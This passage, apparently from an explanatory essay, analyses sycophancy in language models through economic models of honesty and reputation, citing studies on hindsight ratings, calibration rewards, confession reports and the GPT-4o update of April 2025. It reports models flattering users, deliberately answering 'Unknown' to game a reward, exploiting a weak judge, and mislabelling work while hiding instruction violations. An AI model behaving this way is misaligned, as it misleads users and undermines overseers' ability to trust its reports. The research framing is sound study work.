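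The conversations were like those in the earlier shopping experiment. A language model played the customer, chose a product, learned whether it met the customer's requirement, and only then compared the assistants' service. Waiting for thousands of real purchases would be impractical, so a language model also simulated the outcomes, without taking the assistant's claims into account. The assistant could no longer earn a better rating by making a product sound better than it was.

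To test the result on people, the researchers recruited 200 participants and gave them requirements for a purchase. Each participant consulted a version of Llama-3-8b trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings, decided whether to buy, and rated the service before and after learning the outcome. *True utility* is 0 if the participant buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1.

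| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, participants were about equally satisfied with both models, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would see no reason to switch. Yet participants who used the first model did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Early satisfaction was significantly correlated with how well participants had done for the second model, but not for the first.

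The benefit extended slightly beyond shopping. The original model scored 0.685 on a separate sycophancy benchmark, where lower is better. Training it on immediate ratings raised the score to 0.700, while training it on hindsight ratings instead lowered it to 0.667.

Collecting ratings in hindsight removes the motive to raise false hopes, but only about outcomes that raters see. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing got no further information, so if the assistant had wrongly told them that no product was suitable, they never found out. A founder talked out of a good business likewise never finds out that the advice was wrong. Liang and colleagues also describe a fuller version that reveals all the relevant facts, which would expose false warnings too.

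When raters judge with hindsight, it also matters what they judge. Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert wanted to be proved right, and so called every plan sound. If ratings instead reflected the cautious user's gains and losses, they would reward the expert's warnings, because that user does better by following them.

The designer needs a simulator that predicts outcomes well. That is easy when the question is whether a vacuum cleaner has a filter, which can be checked against a product list, and much harder when the question is whether a business will survive. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator is tolerable because the assistant's answers can't influence its errors. But an assistant can still learn to match those errors, and so pander to the simulator instead of the rater. If the simulator predicted that every restaurant would succeed, advice to open one would earn good ratings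 even when the plan was bad.

### Paying for honest confidence

Training can also reward a model based on its stated confidence, once the outcome is known. A *scoring rule* assigns a number to the probability the model stated. The rule is *proper* if the model gets the best score on average by stating the probability it actually believes. A common example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

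Suppose a model is 70% sure that its answer is right.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If a claim has a 70% chance of being true and the model is penalised by the squared distance between its stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), its average penalty is lowest when it states 70%. Stating 90% raises the average as much as stating 50%. If the penalty were the plain distance instead, the average would be lowest at 100%, and the model would learn to claim certainty.

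Rewarding a model with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives the speaker the listener's payoff, so the bias in Crawford and Sobel's terms is zero. It also rules out babbling, because the score depends on the number stated and not on whether anyone believes it. If rater approval adds a bonus of k times the stated confidence to a reward based on the Brier score, the model does best by overstating its confidence by k/2, so with k = 0.2 it claims 80% when it is 70% sure. Readers who learn to subtract ten points don't set off further exaggeration, because the Brier penalty still applies to the number the model states.

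### Keeping the model trying

A model rewarded only for its Brier score has an easy way to cheat. It can give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore give one point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score. If the model's chance of being right is p and it states p, its average reward is

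p − p(1 − p) = p²

The average reward is always higher for an answer that is more likely to be correct, so the model gains nothing by failing on purpose. But this depends on how the reward weights correctness against the Brier score. If the Brier score counts double, the average reward is 2p² − p, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative when p is below one half, so on those questions a deliberate failure, which scores zero, gets a higher reward than an honest attempt.

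Tan, Lin and colleagues found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) that small models do learn this trick. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on one set of questions after training with each of four rewards.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
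| Correctness minus the Brier score | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the weight reduced accuracy most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. The model answered some questions "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Double weighting barely reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to nearly zero on another.

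Damani and colleagues used the safer reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several passages. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a model trained only on correctness. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03 on these questions, and from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics.

A small gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't make confidence informative. A model that was right 62% of the time and gave every answer 62% confidence would have no gap, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Damani and colleagues also measured how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. The rate was 50% for the model trained only on correctness, the same as guessing, and 69% for the calibrated model. The calibrated model's Brier score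 of 0.21 was only about a tenth better than the 0.24 it would have earned by stating its average accuracy every time. Most of the improvement therefore came from dropping false certainty, and a smaller part from giving lower confidence to the answers more likely to be wrong.

On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the gap was still 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training only on correctness. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

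These rewards score a model's stated confidence against the right answer instead of human approval, so the designer must know the right answers during training. They suit factual questions, mathematics and forecasts with known outcomes. For a business plan, developers would have to wait to see how the plan turned out or trust a simulator, as with hindsight ratings.

### Grading that rewards guessing

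Developers can lose these benefits later if they choose between models by accuracy alone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

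Ranking models by accuracy, the share of questions they answer correctly, can favour a model that makes far more errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. They also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain when the answers disagreed. This reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who ranked models by accuracy would reject the method.

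"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes including the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), the model should answer only when its confidence is above t. When t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same penalty as for the cautious user.

Tan and colleagues prove that adding up such scores over many values of t gives a proper reward for confidence. For correctness minus the Brier score, the weight on each threshold t is 2(1 − t). The model's reward is therefore the average payoff of a population of users who each act on an answer when its stated confidence exceeds their own threshold. This population has more bold users than cautious ones. Unlike a reward based on approval, this reward rises only when the model's statements improve these users' decisions. A designer serving mainly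 cautious users could put more weight on high thresholds, and the reward would still be proper.

### A separate report that earns nothing for pleasing

The last design keeps approval as part of the reward for the answer but asks the model for a second statement. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that reports on its own work when prompted after an answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

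In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled each sentence with the required number, although the actual counts were wrong, and then admitted in its report that it had not complied. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. Those cases include ones where the model complied, so if it had misbehaved in a fifth of them, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations.

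The earlier condition for honesty under checking, qc > a, explains why this might work even with a poor judge. Denying a violation in the report earns no approval, so a is zero and any chance of being caught makes honesty earn a higher reward.

OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak judge, which it could fool, for both its answers and its reports. The model increasingly exploited the judge in its answers, and their true accuracy fell. But its reports became more honest, until it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI suggests that a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to produce than an invented one that will pass the judge.

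The designer needs a judge that usually finds true reports more convincing than false ones, but doesn't need to know whether the model complied. Prendergast's problem returns if the judge is wrong in a consistent direction. For example, a judge that couldn't see why an answer was flattering would reward a report that listed no faults in it. OpenAI attributes most missed confessions to genuine confusion, from causes such as ambiguous instructions, so the model may also fail to report flattery that it doesn't recognise as a fault. OpenAI describes testing for scheming, cheating, breaking instructions and hallucination, in experiments that used relatively little data and computation.

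The report helps only users who read it alongside the answer, but for them it could restore most of the value. The generous model says yes to all sound plans and half of the unsound ones, so when half of all plans are sound, its yes alone is worthless to the cautious user. If the model confessed to nine in ten of its false approvals and never confessed wrongly, 95% of the approvals without a confession would be sound. A cautious user who launched only the plans approved without a confession would earn 0.43 on average, compared with 0.5 from a fully honest model.

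This depends on keeping user approval out of the reward for confessions. OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring models. If an application showed them to users, a founder who read that the model's praise was inflated might give the exchange a lower rating. A developer who trained on those ratings, or used them to choose the next model, would again reward the model for reporting nothing to confess.

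## Whether repeated interaction disciplines or deepens flattery

The rewards in the previous section depend on a single answer or conversation. When the same people come back for advice, those who discover that an earlier answer was false may stop listening. Economists use this effect to explain why a speaker with a stake in the outcome might be honest anyway. But returning users also reveal more about what they like to hear, and a model trained for approval can learn to say it.

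### How future trust can pay for honesty

Suppose a speaker advises the same user over many rounds. A lie gains the speaker g once. If the user discovers it, they ignore the speaker from then on, which costs the speaker v in every later round. The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight the speaker gives to the next round relative to the current one, and it is lower if the user may not come back. If the user discovers each lie with probability q, honesty pays when

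g ≤ q × v × δ/(1 − δ)

If g = 1 and v = 0.25, honesty requires δ to be at least 0.8 when the user discovers every lie and at least about 0.89 when they discover only half. If the speaker discounts the future only because the user might leave, this means the user must stay for an average of at least four more rounds in the first case and eight in the second.

The threat to stop listening is believable because babbling is always an equilibrium.

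In Crawford and Sobel's model, a single review conveys nothing when the bias b is 1/4, but repetition can sustain full honesty. Suppose readers learn each plan's true quality afterwards and believe the reviewer until they catch an exaggeration. Exaggerating gains the reviewer at most b², or 0.0625, but the babbling that follows lowers its payoff by 1/12, or about 0.083, in every later round. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if the discount factor δ is at least 0.43.

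Slow discovery makes honesty much harder to sustain, because the speaker can keep lying until the first lie comes to light. If that takes k rounds, honesty requires

δ^k ≥ g/(g + v)

With the same g and v, the right-hand side is 0.8. If discovery takes ten rounds, δ must be at least 0.978, which means an average of 44 further rounds instead of four. A founder could easily ask a model ten questions before finding out whether the first answer was good.

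### Public records in place of commitment

A user who asks for advice only once can't punish the speaker, but they can read what earlier users reported. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) studies whether such records can replace the commitment that Kamenica and Gentzkow assume.

In their example, a seller meets a new customer in each round. One product in three is good, and only the seller knows which. Customers buy if a product is at least as likely to be good as bad, and the seller earns 1 per sale. In a single round, the seller would recommend everything, so nobody would buy. A seller who could commit to a rule would recommend every good product and half of the bad ones, and make a sale two thirds of the time.

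Now suppose each buyer leaves a public review that is right with probability p. After a bad review of a recommended product, customers ignore the seller for long enough to cancel the gain from a false recommendation. This makes honesty an equilibrium, but customers sometimes punish an honest seller because of a mistaken review. The seller's average payoff is (2p − 1)/(3p), which is 0.33 with perfect reviews and 0.25 when reviews are right 80% of the time.

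Even with perfect reviews, the seller can't earn more than 0.33. To recommend only half of the bad products, the seller must be as willing to recommend a bad product as not to, so the punishment for each false recommendation has to cancel the whole gain from it. Best and Quigley prove that, outside special cases, a patient speaker can do as well as a committed one only if feedback is perfect and the best committed rule involves no randomising.

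Showing customers less of the record solves this problem. Suppose a website shows only whether a seller's overall rating is good or bad. After a long run of reviews, the site counts the bad ones and gives a seller with too many a bad rating for a fixed period. Mistaken reviews nearly average out over a long run, so an honest seller rarely gets a bad rating. Customers don't know when the next count is due, so they can't tell when the seller could safely lie. A patient seller can then earn almost as much as a committed one.

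This replaces commitment, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. Under the rule the seller likes best, half of the recommended products are bad, and customers gain nothing on average. The website determines which rule the seller can keep using by limiting how many bad reviews it tolerates. A strict limit would enforce something close to honesty, while a limit of half of all recommendations would permit the seller's favourite rule.

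A record of an adviser's recommendations can be useful even if nobody checks whether they were right. In 2002, the National Association of Securities Dealers made American brokerages publish the distribution of their recommendations. Best and Quigley cite research showing that "buy" recommendations then fell from 60% to 42% of the total, and that prices responded more strongly to each "buy". A developer could similarly publish how often its model calls business plans sound. If half of the plans are sound and the model approves 80%, readers can work out that at least three in eight of its approvals are wrong.

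### Advisers with a reputation to protect

A record of accurate advice is weaker evidence of honesty if the adviser has a reason to build one. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a listener who is unsure of an adviser's motives. A hostile adviser may give accurate advice for a while to earn trust, then exploit that trust when the gain from lying is large enough.

In the earlier example, with δ = 0.9 and certain discovery, future trust is worth 2.25 to the speaker. A hostile adviser tells the truth until a lie would gain more than that. Suppose a user thinks an adviser is equally likely to be honest or hostile, and gets 20 accurate answers to minor questions. Both kinds of adviser would have given those answers, so the user should still put the chance of honesty at 50% when asking what to do with their savings.

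Trusting a new partner with only small decisions at first seems a natural defence, and Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found that it can be the best arrangement in a related model where the listener's bias is hidden, rather than the speaker's. When the possible bias is large, the stakes must grow each round to give a biased party a reason to behave well early on. If the bias is as large as the gap between the two possible states, each round must matter four times as much as the one before. Over four rounds, about three quarters of the total stakes then fall in the last, when a biased party has no later rounds to behave well for.

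Reputation can also make a well-meaning adviser dishonest. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who may share the listener's interests or may always push for the same action. The well-meaning adviser wants only to help the listener, now and later, but it must avoid looking biased if its later advice is to be taken seriously.

Suppose plans are equally likely to be strong or weak. Half of reviewers are honest and judge plans correctly 80% of the time, and the other half praise every plan. The table shows the probability that a reader should assign to a reviewer being honest after one review, if honest reviewers report their actual judgments.

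| Review | The plan turns out strong | The plan turns out weak |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong" | 44% | 17% |
| "Weak" | 100% | 100% |

Before the review, the reader thought there was a 50% chance that the reviewer was honest. Because a biased reviewer praises more often, even correct praise lowers a reviewer's reputation, and even unfair criticism raises it. If the reader and the honest reviewer both want to minimise squared error, an honest reviewer who sees a strong plan does better by calling it weak once the next decision matters more than about 12 times as much as this one. Morris proves that if reputation matters enough, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which even an unbiased reviewer's statements carry no information.

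Morris also finds two benefits that can outweigh this harm. Reputation makes biased advisers more restrained, and early advice helps the listener learn which kind of adviser they have. The distortion can go in either direction, and *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that unbiased experts sometimes gain by taking the unpopular position. A developer whose model has become known for flattery has an incentive like that of Morris's good adviser, and might train the model to criticise good work. This would lose information, just as an excessive penalty for agreement does.

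### Who bears the loss of trust

In all these models, the speaker who lies bears the later loss of trust. With a language model, the developer bears it instead. The model's parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation, so it doesn't change when a user stops believing it. The idealised RLHF training formula counts only the reward for the current answer, which amounts to a discount factor of zero.

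Giving future rewards more weight would not be enough. Calvano and colleagues set their learning speaker's weight on future payoffs to zero, then found that a positive weight made no qualitative difference. Their algorithm doesn't take past rounds into account, and their listeners respond to its current rule regardless of its earlier lies. It therefore can't learn that a lie in one round reduces trust in the next.

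The developer does have a long-term interest in keeping users' trust, and it can change the reward or withdraw a model that has lost that trust. But first it has to find out that the model misled people. People usually rate advice before they see its consequences, and hindsight feedback can only partly correct this problem.

Flattery may not reduce later use. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot, although those in Conlon and Schwardmann's study were slightly less willing. If flattery brings users back, v is negative, and repeated interaction gives the developer another reason to allow flattery.

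### Repeated pressure within a conversation

Most tests of repeated interaction put pressure on a model within one conversation. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested 17 models over five turns in three situations. In debates, the model had to defend an assigned position while the user repeated the same disagreement without giving reasons. In the other two, the user asked a question that assumed either a stereotype or a false claim, then defended the assumption with anecdotes and claims of evidence. GPT-4o judged the replies. The table shows the average number of turns, out of a maximum of five, that some of the models lasted before giving way.

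| Model | Debate | Stereotypes | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 2.73 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 2.31 | 2.98 |

Larger models and those trained to reason mostly held out longer. Models that almost never gave way in a debate, where they had a stated position to defend, still failed early when a question contained a hidden assumption. These are all older models, but stronger models also gave way under longer pressure in Tang and colleagues' 25-turn conversations.

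Hong and colleagues' results are mixed, though they conclude that alignment training makes sycophancy worse. Among models that took the assigned side in their first reply, the smallest Llama kept it in the second 94% of the time before this training and 45% after. The figure fell from 71% to 15% for the smallest Qwen but rose from 89% to 100% for the largest. On false facts, the trained Qwen and Gemma models took longer to give way than the untrained ones, while the trained Llama models gave way sooner.

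The wording of the prompt also made a large difference in debates. The smallest Qwen averaged 1.10 turns when the prompt encouraged independent thinking and 4.02 when it instructed the model to reason as a third person called Andrew. On false facts, the same change lowered the average slightly, from 1.83 to 1.75.

These tests leave out what makes repetition useful in the economic models. The simulated user never learns the truth or stops trusting a model that gives in, so the model faces no later penalty. More turns only give the user more chances to get the model to agree.

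### What a returning user reveals

Longer relationships could deepen flattery even if users never argue, because the model learns what they think. Prendergast's yes-man illustrates this. In the earlier example, the model's own estimate of a plan was 0.4, its hint of the rater's opinion was 0.7 with a standard error of 0.1, and the answer that earned the most approval was 0.65. If one conversation instead gives a hint with a standard error of 0.4, the answer that earns the most approval is only 0.47, compared with an honest answer of 0.41. After 16 conversations with independent hints that average 0.7, the standard error falls to 0.1 and the answer that earns the most approval rises to 0.65, although the model has learned nothing more about the plan.

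*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 American students sent a study chatbot the questions they would normally ask a language model, an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no history, with a participant's full conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

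| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

A 45-point increase can make a favourable verdict much less informative. Suppose half of the people who ask are in the right, and Gemini correctly supports all of them. Without a history, a person it supported would have a 77% chance of being in the right. With a memory profile, the chance would be 57%.

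In three models, the profiles had a larger effect than the conversations they came from, although they contained no more information about participants. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which accompanied the profiles, may matter more than the history. Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user, since long conversations from an unrelated dataset also made Llama 15 points more sycophantic and Gemini 9 points more.

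Pandering does not fully explain the advice results. For the two models tested on this, how accurately the model could describe a participant's personality had no significant effect on sycophancy. Pandering better explains the results for politics. Jain and colleagues also had participants rate, on a scale from 1 to 4, how closely explanations of American policy matched their own views. Conversation history alone made no significant difference to the ratings, but participants rated the explanations 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to their views when the model could accurately infer those views.

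Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested user profiles and also found large differences between models, with almost no effect on Claude 4.6 Opus. A model can therefore use what it knows about a user without becoming much more agreeable.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of a model's flattery hurting its developer is the GPT-4o update mentioned at the start, after which the model validated a user who claimed to feel like a god. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

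Suppose the main reward gives one point more for correcting a user's mistake than for agreeing with it, and three separate changes each add 0.4 points for agreeing. With any one change, correcting still scores 0.6 points higher. With all three, agreeing scores 0.2 points higher, so a developer who tested the changes one at a time would never see agreeing score higher.

The update also did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and chose to trust the positive results from users. Those users judged the model in much the same way as the people whose ratings had helped train it, so they were unlikely to expose the sycophancy that those ratings had rewarded.

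OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

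This is evidence that a developer's concern for its reputation can limit flattery, at least when the flattery is easy to notice. It is weaker evidence that reputation limits milder flattery, which users may like and never report. OpenAI did not publish a measurement of how much sycophancy had increased or a comparison that isolated the effect of the ratings. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

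OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give far more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company later added that it would test for sycophancy before each release and could block a launch because of a model's behaviour, even if users in trials approved. In the repeated game, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction raises the discount factor, which helps only if users eventually learn which answers were wrong. Testing for sycophancy raises the chance of discovery without relying on users to notice, but the tests must cover the kinds of flattery that the model has learned.
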